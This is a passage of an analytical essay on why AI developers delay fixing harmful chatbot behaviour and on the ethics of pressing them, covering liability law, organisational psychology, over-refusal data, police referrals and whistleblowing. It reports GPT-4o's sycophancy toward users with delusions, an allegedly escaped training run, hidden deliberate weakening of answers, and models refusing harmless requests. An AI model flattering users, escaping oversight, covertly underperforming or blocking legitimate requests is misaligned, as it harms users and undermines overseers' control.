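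GPT-4o fits this description fairly well. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), one of the first signs of trouble came in March 2025, ten months after the model's release, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. By then hundreds of millions of people were using the chatbot. OpenAI took almost another year to retire the model from ChatGPT.

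The dilemma applies much less to Grok's image editing, because consumer groups had warned of such misuse before the feature appeared. Hosted AI is also physically easier to change than the technologies that worried people in 1980, since changing it doesn't require digging up roads or rebuilding power stations. Most of the difficulty comes from users' dependence on it.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that researchers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with Collingridge's answers to it. He recommended keeping several technical options open, making technology less sensitive to error and managing how deeply it becomes entrenched. He also thought a system of many small units left more choices than one that depended on a few large ones. A chatbot developer could follow this advice by releasing a model to a limited group first and keeping an older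 model ready, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's fallback. But running extra models costs money, and users can demand to keep an old model that is still available, even when it is the faulty one.

### Whether a repair admits liability

A company facing a lawsuit may worry that a jury will take a new safeguard as proof that the old product was defective. But under US Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff may not use a later measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning (Counsel Stack, *Federal Rules of Evidence*). The committee that wrote the rule did not want to discourage people from making things safer (Hawaii State Legislature, *Rule 407 Commentary*).

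The rule lets a court admit the repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness. If the defendant disputes that it controlled the product or that a precaution was feasible, the repair may also be used to prove that point. *§ 13.08 Admissibility for Other Purposes* gives the example of a highway contractor that put up warning signs after an accident. The court let the plaintiff use the signs to show that the contractor controlled the site, but not that it had been negligent. If OpenAI told a federal jury that parental controls had been impossible in April 2025, a plaintiff could point out that it released them five months later. A defendant can usually avoid this exception by conceding that the safeguard was feasible.

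Timing is a bigger problem for a company with millions of users. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* notes that since 1997 the federal rule has not covered measures taken before the plaintiff's injury. OpenAI introduced parental controls after Adam Raine's death. A new plaintiff injured after that introduction, for example in December 2025, could therefore try to use the controls as evidence that the company already knew about the danger.

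State courts have their own rules. Hawaii's rule excludes evidence of repairs only when it is offered to prove negligence or culpable conduct. Texas Evidence's *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* says a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer about a defect is admissible to prove the defect. Federal courts long disagreed about whether the federal Rule 407 applied to product liability, a dispute traced in Stephenson's *Alone and Out of Excuses*. The rule's current text resolves this by naming product defects. But the Raines sued in a California state court, and California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version does not apply to strict liability.

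Rule 407 therefore removes only part of developers' fear that a repair will be used against them. It also limits only what a plaintiff can use at trial. Lawyers can still request records of the repair during discovery, and journalists can still write about it. A company's written explanation of what went wrong may get less protection than the repair itself, so its lawyers have a reason to keep announcements vague. Users and other developers then learn less from the failure.

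The fear did not stop Character.AI or OpenAI from adding safeguards while families were suing them. Leaving a known fault in place is also risky, because the next injured person can argue that the company knew and did nothing.

### Safety staff without control of the schedule

Safety staff may find a fault that only the product team can repair, while the legal team decides what the company may say about it. The work needs all three teams, and any of them can delay it. Shane Jones ran into this problem when Microsoft told him to take his findings to OpenAI.

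*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews about five years of research on people who do responsible AI work, much of it on fairness and privacy. Senior managers often focused hiring on building products and models. Practitioners had to work within product teams' schedules and budgets, which left too little time for proper evaluations. Many took on tasks beyond their formal jobs, and the studies often cite understaffing as a major cause of burnout. More companies created dedicated roles in 2024 and 2025, but staffing still varied widely. Start-ups had even more trouble supporting the work because they were trying to survive.

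In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners across roles and industries described workplaces that put speed and measurable performance ahead of ethical reflection. The study attributes ethical failures more to deadlines, funding expectations and performance targets than to indifferent individuals. *Organization Matters* (2025), which examines red teaming, points to research on companies that adopt safety policies without changing their practices. It adds that companies have reason to withhold red-team results because publishing them could damage their reputation.

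These studies rely largely on practitioners' accounts of their own work, and people in any department may think it needs more staff. The findings may also apply less well to the largest AI developers, because they have dedicated safety teams. But practitioners in several studies make the same complaint about schedules, and they describe a specific way a repair can be passed over for other work, so the complaint deserves some weight.

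O'Brien and colleagues recommend a permanent team to maintain the procedures for corrections, modelled on the security operations centres that watch companies' networks around the clock. Such a team still depends on managers for its budget, and a written procedure doesn't guarantee a quick decision. OpenAI had a rule for pausing work within an hour, but it allegedly let an escaped training run continue for two hours.

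### Targets based on engagement

Suppose a manager has to raise daily use by 5%, the goal set in OpenAI's October 2025 memo. If a new safeguard reduces use, the manager can see the drop on a chart the next morning. The chart won't show a suicide that the safeguard prevents, and even a careful study may take months to detect a benefit. The manager can care about users' safety and still approve too few safeguards, because a drop in use is so much easier to see than prevented harm.

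A company can correct for this by letting behaviour problems block a release, as OpenAI promised after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, or by tying pay to safety. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests bonuses for following a company's safety rules and penalties for breaking them. Choosing what to reward is difficult. Staff can earn a bonus for more crisis referrals by showing a hotline number to people who don't need one, and a bonus for fewer reported incidents could discourage reporting.

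### How warning signs become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. Vaughan concluded that most of those involved had followed NASA's procedures and did not believe they were gambling with lives.

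Millions of chatbot conversations end harmlessly every day, which constantly reassures the developer. Staff who see hundreds of odd alerts and no disaster will gradually stop treating the alerts as warnings. This may have happened at OpenAI in June 2026, when employees linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised letting it continue. The public record doesn't show whether they had seen and dismissed similar activity before, so they may instead have misjudged a new problem.

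Vaughan's account is a detailed history of one organisation, and she chose a case that ended in disaster. Companies tolerate many small anomalies that never hurt anyone, and stopping for all of them would make most work impossible. A sensible precaution is to set a written limit before release and require someone outside the team to approve any exception. But NASA also had formal reviews. Outside reviewers get much of their information from the team, and after enough harmless exceptions they may become as relaxed as the team.

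### Commitment to past decisions

Executives may also defend a product because they chose to release it. In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions should receive development money, while others learned that someone else had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to divide a further $20 million. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division more of the new money than any other group did. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

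The evidence for Staw's result is mixed. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one failed replication and one with mixed results. In the failed one, 365 participants gave more to the more promising division, regardless of who had made the first choice. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans in advance, found partial support for Staw. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021), an experimental economics study, found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and when the news meant a financial loss. The tendency probably exists in some conditions, but it is less reliable than its fame suggests.

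It is also unclear how well Staw's finding applies to AI companies. His students managed imaginary money for a few minutes, while an executive may have spent years on a product and answers to colleagues and a board. More importantly, the students learned that their investment was losing money. A harmful chatbot can be a commercial success, as GPT-4o was, and an executive may keep it running for the profits rather than to defend an old decision. Some companies also reverse themselves quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic update within days of releasing it.

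The usual remedy is to let someone who did not approve the release decide whether to correct it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation instead of a classroom and found conditional support. But a newcomer knows less about the system, and isn't really independent if they report to the original decision-maker.

### Blame and loyalty

Changing course can also damage a leader's reputation. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) asked 429 people to judge a chief executive who had nearly finished developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. Participants rated executives who finished the product higher for integrity and benevolence than those who gave it up. In a second experiment, with 602 people, participants entrusted 29% more money to someone who had persisted than to someone who had not, a modest difference (d = 0.34).

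In a third experiment, 1,589 people made the choice themselves. Those who persisted went on to return 15% more money to a partner, so observers had some reason to trust them. People were no more likely to persist when others could see their choice, which suggests they were not persisting just for show.

These experiments measured trust, not how people respond to accusations. They suggest that an executive who reverses a decision under public attack risks looking unreliable as well as mistaken. But in the scenario, persisting wasted only the company's money. Observers might trust an executive less for persisting with a product that was hurting children, which the experiments didn't test.

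An angry denial does not reliably predict what a company will do. Amazon disputed the audit of its face-analysis software but later released a version with a much smaller gap between groups. Critics can make such a change easier by describing the fault and how to reproduce it without speculating about anyone's motives. An internal review that looks for causes before deciding whom to punish may help staff speak honestly, but it can also let a manager who ignored repeated warnings escape responsibility.

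Employees may stay silent out of loyalty or because they share in the company's success. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that they may censor themselves when talking to outside reviewers, particularly if a release or a rise in the company's value rewards everyone. Confidentiality agreements add to the problem, since staff may not know what they can legally reveal. This argument is based on incentives, not on data about how often people stay silent. Loyalty can also lead employees to object if they think a bad release would harm the company. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

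The same paper recommends anonymous surveys, confidential interviews, protection for whistleblowers and clear explanations of what employees may share. Anonymity is hard to guarantee on a small team, where a technical detail can reveal who reported a fault. Leaving that detail out protects the employee but may make the report too vague to act on.

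## The ethics of pressing a developer

A developer that resists a new safeguard may be protecting its income, but it may also be right, because safeguards can do harm. People who press for a safeguard want to change a product that others chose and often like, so they need a good reason to interfere and an acceptable way of doing it.

### The case for pressing

A chatbot's developer collects the revenue, while other people, some of whom never used it, bear much of the risk. The women whose photographs Grok altered had no agreement with xAI, and a person a ChatGPT user plans to attack has none with OpenAI. They can't protect themselves by reading the terms of service or choosing another product.

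Users chose the product, but they know far less about it than the developer does, and agreeing to a risk means little if only the company knows how large it is. OpenAI can count the conversations its systems flag and the tests its models fail, while a parent sees only one family's account.

The developer can also change a hosted model for all its users at once, whereas a parent can watch only their own children's phones. Most people expect more of someone who can easily prevent a serious harm, and more still of someone whose product contributes to it.

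These reasons are weaker in some cases. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies, and nobody can fairly blame a company for ignoring a fault it had no way to discover. The reasons justify asking for some remedy, but not for whichever safeguard a campaigner prefers. A badly chosen safeguard may only move the harm to other people.

### Adults who are not at risk

Many safeguards restrict adults who were never in danger, and OpenAI has made avoiding this a principle. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that the company's internal phrase for it is "Treat our adult users like adults". For example, ChatGPT should not flirt by default, but it should if an adult asks. It should not explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. If a teenager asks, it should refuse to flirt or to help with such a story.

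A month later Altman announced that OpenAI would allow erotica for adults. He had already admitted that tighter rules made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users" (Storyboard18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*). He told critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025).

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that only harm to others justifies coercing an adult. But he would let a bystander pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg, a 20th-century legal philosopher, defended a similar position called soft paternalism, which permits interference only when a choice isn't truly voluntary, perhaps because the person is a child, misinformed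 or severely disturbed. Hard paternalism also permits overriding informed and settled choices.

Altman's position is close to the soft version. According to Futurism, he wrote that OpenAI would still prohibit harm to others and treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from other users. Someone who holds this view can accept age rules and crisis referrals without accepting a general ban on dark or sexual subjects.

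The objection that safeguards restrict users' freedom doesn't apply to safeguards that protect other people. A man who can't use Grok to undress a colleague in a photo has lost some freedom, but the rule exists to protect her. The objection is also weaker when the chatbot has influenced the user's choice. An adult who wants to keep talking to a chatbot that flatters him and confirms his delusions may be less free than he appears.

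This objection is much stronger against a rule that stops informed adults from doing something that endangers nobody else. In such cases, a developer can often set a cautious default and let adults change it. That doesn't solve the problem of the story about suicide, because a suicidal adult can claim to be writing fiction. The developer must either refuse some novelists or fulfil requests from some people who are in danger. How strict it should be depends partly on how many harmless requests it would refuse.

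### How often models refuse harmless requests

Models often refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmless and toxic prompts and used other language models to classify the answers. The table shows results for five of the models on a test whose harmless prompts look risky.

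| Model | Harmless requests refused | Toxic requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). With so few models, the true correlation could still be moderate in either direction. But Qwen did well on both counts, and Airavata was unsafe even though it refused two in five harmless requests. A campaigner who asks only for more refusals may therefore make the product worse without making it safer.

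The wrongful refusals also affected some groups more than others, and a safeguard against hatred made it harder for Jewish people to talk about themselves. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor refused to respond to someone who wrote of being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

These are mostly small, older models, and the rates for recent commercial ones are far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares the bare model with the one on the company's website, which has safety instructions in its system prompt. The instructions raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%. They also raised the refusal rate for sensitive but harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%.

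Harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones, so that trade-off is less favorable than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that users send a thousand sensitive but harmless requests for every harmful one. The instructions would then cause about 70 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer they prevented. That may still be worthwhile if the harmful answer could help someone die and the refused users lose a minute, but it would not be if the harmful answer was only rude.

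Anthropic ran and graded this test itself, and left out the classifiers that screen the real product, which matter a good deal in biology and cybersecurity. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) attributed Claude 4 Opus's much higher refusal rate on biology questions to these classifiers. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers will keep blocking some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution". The comparison between developers shows no general trade-off, but tightening a single model can still have drawbacks. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

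An average can also hide which people lose the most. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 invented conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), Fable 5 refused three, and the other 18 refused none. Opus 5's refusals were concentrated on questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about a patient's care. The rate is low, but people who make such requests have a legitimate and sometimes urgent need.

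The wording of a refusal matters too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) warns that a moralising refusal may deepen the distress of people with thoughts of self-harm, many of whom already feel ashamed. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trains models to refuse supportively, for example by declining the request and then helping the user identify their main worry and find someone to talk to. Supportive wording wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the refusal itself, but it removes the harm done by moralising, which no one has reason to defend.

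### Privacy and the fear of being reported

People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a doctor or a lawyer, and Altman wants the law to give those conversations similar protection. He accepts exceptions that let staff review threats to someone's life or plans to harm others. For now, chatbot conversations generally have no such legal privilege, as The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* points out.

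OpenAI's staff disagreed about when to refer users to the police. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 about ten difficult cases. OpenAI was then referring about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, and its investigators wanted to refer many more. Its lawyers argued for users' privacy and warned of the distress an unannounced police visit causes a young person and their family.

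Those figures come from unnamed insiders, but they are a rough baseline for the more than 200 referrals OpenAI announced for three months of 2026. At that pace, the company is making over 25 times as many referrals as before. Police are therefore visiting more people because of what they typed, and outsiders can't tell how many of the visits were mistakes.

Individual cases can be used to argue for or against reporting users to the police. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described plans to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. A court gave him eight years' probation and forbade him to contact her or own a gun, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*. In another case, OpenAI's leaders decided not to report a Texas teenager who had spent hours role-playing a shooting at his own school, and the employees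 who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by him since. The outcome alone doesn't show whether either decision was reasonable at the time.

Doctors' confidentiality also has limits. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The comparison supports some reporting by chatbot companies, but it is limited because a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read a stranger's messages after software has scanned everyone's.

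The fear that monitoring will keep people from seeking help is plausible, but so far it rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. NDTV's *ChatGPT's New 'Duty To Warn'* raises this concern about Trusted Contact, a feature that alerts a person the user has named if software and human reviewers see signs of serious distress. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29 when she confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. An alert might have brought her help, but she might not have told the chatbot either if she had expected one.

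OpenAI could investigate this by introducing alerts in some regions before others and comparing how often people disclose such thoughts. Until someone does, it is sensible to keep the intrusion proportionate to the danger. Trusted Contact shares no transcripts and lets the user choose who receives the alert. Reporting a user to the police for an imminent threat to someone else requires stronger evidence, but not the user's consent.

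AI developers can seem to face demands for both more and less privacy. In May 2026 four Canadian privacy commissioners found that OpenAI had trained early models on personal information without valid consent, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. Families were already suing the company for failing to report a user. A company can meet both demands by collecting less personal information for training and reporting only grave threats. Age checks do involve a conflict, since adults must hand over data to prove that a rule doesn't apply to them. Altman calls this a worthwhile compromise.

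### Rules that no legislature passed

Successful pressure can give a few people control over a product that hundreds of millions use. The Pentagon tried to get Anthropic to remove its limits, grieving users got GPT-4o back for a time, and Canada's ministers asked for a new reporting threshold before any law required one. None of them represented everyone the change would affect.

The objection is sound, but it applies equally to leaving things as they are. No legislature passed OpenAI's old reporting threshold either. Altman is right that nobody elected him, yet he decides both what ChatGPT permits and what it forbids. Since a developer can't avoid making rules for its users, it is better to ask whether the people affected can learn about a rule, argue against it and get it changed. They are more able to do so when supporters publish and defend a demand than when a minister or a large customer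 makes a private call. A legislature can also replace the resulting rule later, if it knows about the change.

Officials need stricter limits than campaigners because they can punish a company that refuses. The leading US case on informal government pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that she had used private meetings and guidance letters to push those companies into dropping it as a customer. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the NRA claimed she had made what the court called a "not-so-subtle, sanctions-backed threat" to the insurer Lloyd's.

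The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these claims, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may criticise a view forcefully and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use state power to punish or suppress it, according to JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024). The court relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission pressed distributors not to carry certain books. SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch saw the key question as whether a reasonable person would view the official's conduct as a threat to use government power against someone to punish or stop their speech. A federal appeals court nevertheless dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025, according to the references in the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

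The ruling protects speech, so it applies to only some demands for safeguards. An attorney general who threatens to enforce a valid consumer law unless a company repairs its parental alerts is doing their ordinary job. But threatening an unrelated tax investigation unless a chatbot stops criticising the governor would very probably violate the First Amendment. A demand that chatbots stop flattering users or offering opinions falls between these cases, and US courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

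The official's purpose can be hard to establish. Two courts disagreed about whether the Defense Department had excluded Anthropic for its public criticism or for refusing a contract term, and each court's answer largely decided its ruling.

*Vullo* is most relevant when officials pressure app stores, payment companies or cloud providers instead of the developer. Techdirt's *Unanimous SCOTUS To States* quotes the court's observation that intermediaries are often "less invested in the speaker's message" and so give in sooner. An official who asks a payment company to stop serving a chatbot because of its political answers is doing what the NRA accused Vullo of doing. If the service sells illegal sexual images of real people, far less protected speech is at stake, but the official should still name the law and the violation.

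The First Amendment doesn't bind Canada's ministers, and their demands were about when OpenAI calls the police, which is mainly conduct rather than speech. But the moral reasoning behind *Vullo* still applies to officials outside the United States. They should state openly what they want and what power they would use, and they shouldn't use a power that Parliament granted for another purpose.

### Comparing the means

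A good cause doesn't justify every method. Four tests help to separate acceptable methods from unacceptable ones: whether the claims are true, whether the pressure is proportionate to the harm, whether it hurts people who aren't responsible, and whether the company can answer before the damage is done.

| Means | Main strength | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Private argument | The company can answer fully, and nobody else suffers | The public can't check the claims or learn of the risk |
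| Publication | Anyone can test the evidence | An exaggeration spreads further than its correction; details of a flaw can help attackers |
| Boycott | Each person withdraws only their own money | Staff and dependent businesses may suffer for a decision they didn't make |
| Hunger strike | Protesters risk their own health, not other people's | The pressure grows with their suffering, whether or not the demand is sound |
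| Leak | It can reveal what the company hides | It can expose users, colleagues or security secrets, and gives no chance to reply first |
| Threat | An honest warning lets the company avoid the consequence | It can become coercion unrelated to the fault |

Campaigners should normally start by arguing with the developer in private, but they needn't keep the matter private while people are getting hurt. Gender Shades combined private argument with publication by giving the companies seven weeks to respond before the results came out. That would be too long to wait if a fault were injuring people now, but publishing the details of a jailbreak immediately would be reckless if anyone could copy it.

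A hunger strike involves little deception or harm to others, but a company can't sensibly adopt a policy because someone is willing to starve for it, since people with opposite demands could do the same. A hunger strike makes most sense as a way to get a hearing and very little sense as a way to settle a technical question.

Leaks need the most justification. Delmas (2015) treats unauthorised disclosure of government secrets as wrong on its face but permissible under certain conditions. A company's secrets have less democratic authority behind them than a state's, but its files also contain private information about other people. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, define whistleblowing by its purpose of revealing misconduct or danger to the public interest. According to AMSE, an economics school in Marseille, they require disclosures to inform their audience and rest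 on adequate evidence, and they use a "harm test" instead of judging intent directly because motives are hard to see. The insiders who described OpenAI's referral meeting could explain the dispute without naming the Texas teenager. Publishing his conversations would have exposed a minor and added little to the argument.

Threats range from the legitimate to the criminal. A parent may threaten to sue, and a customer may threaten to leave, because each has a right to do so and the consequence is related to the complaint. Hegseth's threat to cut Anthropic off from military contractors' unrelated business was disproportionate and risked harming others. Threatening violence against staff is wrong however dangerous the product is, and it gives a company good reason to stop listening.

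### When an employee may or must go public

Employees owe their employer some loyalty, and they know things outsiders don't. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed conditions for going public that The Ethics Centre, an Australian charity, describes as the standard framework in business ethics:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public or its users.
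2. The employee has reported the danger to a superior.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has used up the other internal channels, as far as the board if necessary.
4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the change, and that success is worth the personal risk.

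De George held that the first three conditions make going public permissible and that all five make it a duty. Ethics Sage, a business ethics blog, lists all five as conditions for permission. Under that stricter version, even an employee with strong evidence would be forbidden to speak out if the company was unlikely to change.

The second and third conditions fit a slow-moving fault better than an emergency. Shane Jones could spend three months raising his concerns about Copilot Designer, but a reviewer who believes a user is about to attack someone doesn't have time to work through every level of management. Such a reviewer can also tell only the police, which is a smaller step than going public.

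The standard theory of whistleblowing rests on a duty to prevent serious harm when one can do so with little sacrifice. The best-known criticism of it is *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), by the philosopher Michael Davis. Davis objected that whistleblowers usually sacrifice a great deal, often fail to prevent the harm, and sometimes reveal wrongs, such as deception, that physically injured nobody. The theory therefore explains few of the cases people most admire. Davis based the duty on complicity instead. He argued that employees whose own work contributes to a serious wrong must stop contributing, and may have to reveal the wrong to do so.

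Davis's account rightly gives a tester whose approval helped to release a faulty model a stronger duty to speak than a colleague who only heard about it. It also avoids an awkward result of the fifth condition, under which a company could reduce its employees' duty to speak by becoming known for ignoring criticism. But because Davis bases the duty on complicity, his account offers little guidance for an employee who discovers a grave danger in a product they never worked on. De George's emphasis on harm and evidence remains the better guide for that person.

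### What developers owe people whom a safeguard harms

A safeguard can harm people by mistake or by working as intended, and these harms call for different remedies. If age prediction classes an adult as a child, or the company wrongly closes a novelist's account, the developer owes that person a prompt correction by someone with the authority to reverse the decision. If a rule works as intended but a historian can no longer get details of past attacks, the developer owes the historian an explanation and, where it is safe, another route, such as verified access for researchers. It doesn't owe anyone permanent access to a dangerous version of the system.

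Neither remedy is possible if users don't know about the restriction. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, in a passage quoted in Hacker News' *System Card*, said that limits on helping to develop rival AI models "will not be visible to the user". Someone who got a deliberately weaker answer might have blamed their own question or built on a bad result. Anthropic backed down a day after release. A developer may need to hide how a classifier works so that attackers can't evade it, but can almost always tell users that a classifier has intervened.

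The more harm a safeguard does by mistake, the more the developer owes the people affected. For a wrongful refusal, it need do little more than provide an easy way to report the mistake and publish its error rates. If it removes a feature that people have paid for, it should offer a refund. A mistaken police referral can frighten a family and leave a record, so the developer should correct its own files, tell the police that it was wrong, and compensate the person if its review was careless. Someone whom OpenAI's reviewers had wrongly marked as dangerous would need to see, correct and delete their personal information, but the Canadian commissioners found that the company had given people no easily accessible way to do so.

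Those who pressed for the safeguard share some of this responsibility. They can't issue refunds or reopen accounts, but they can ask the developer to report error rates when they request the safeguard, and publicly support loosening it if it hurts more people than it protects.
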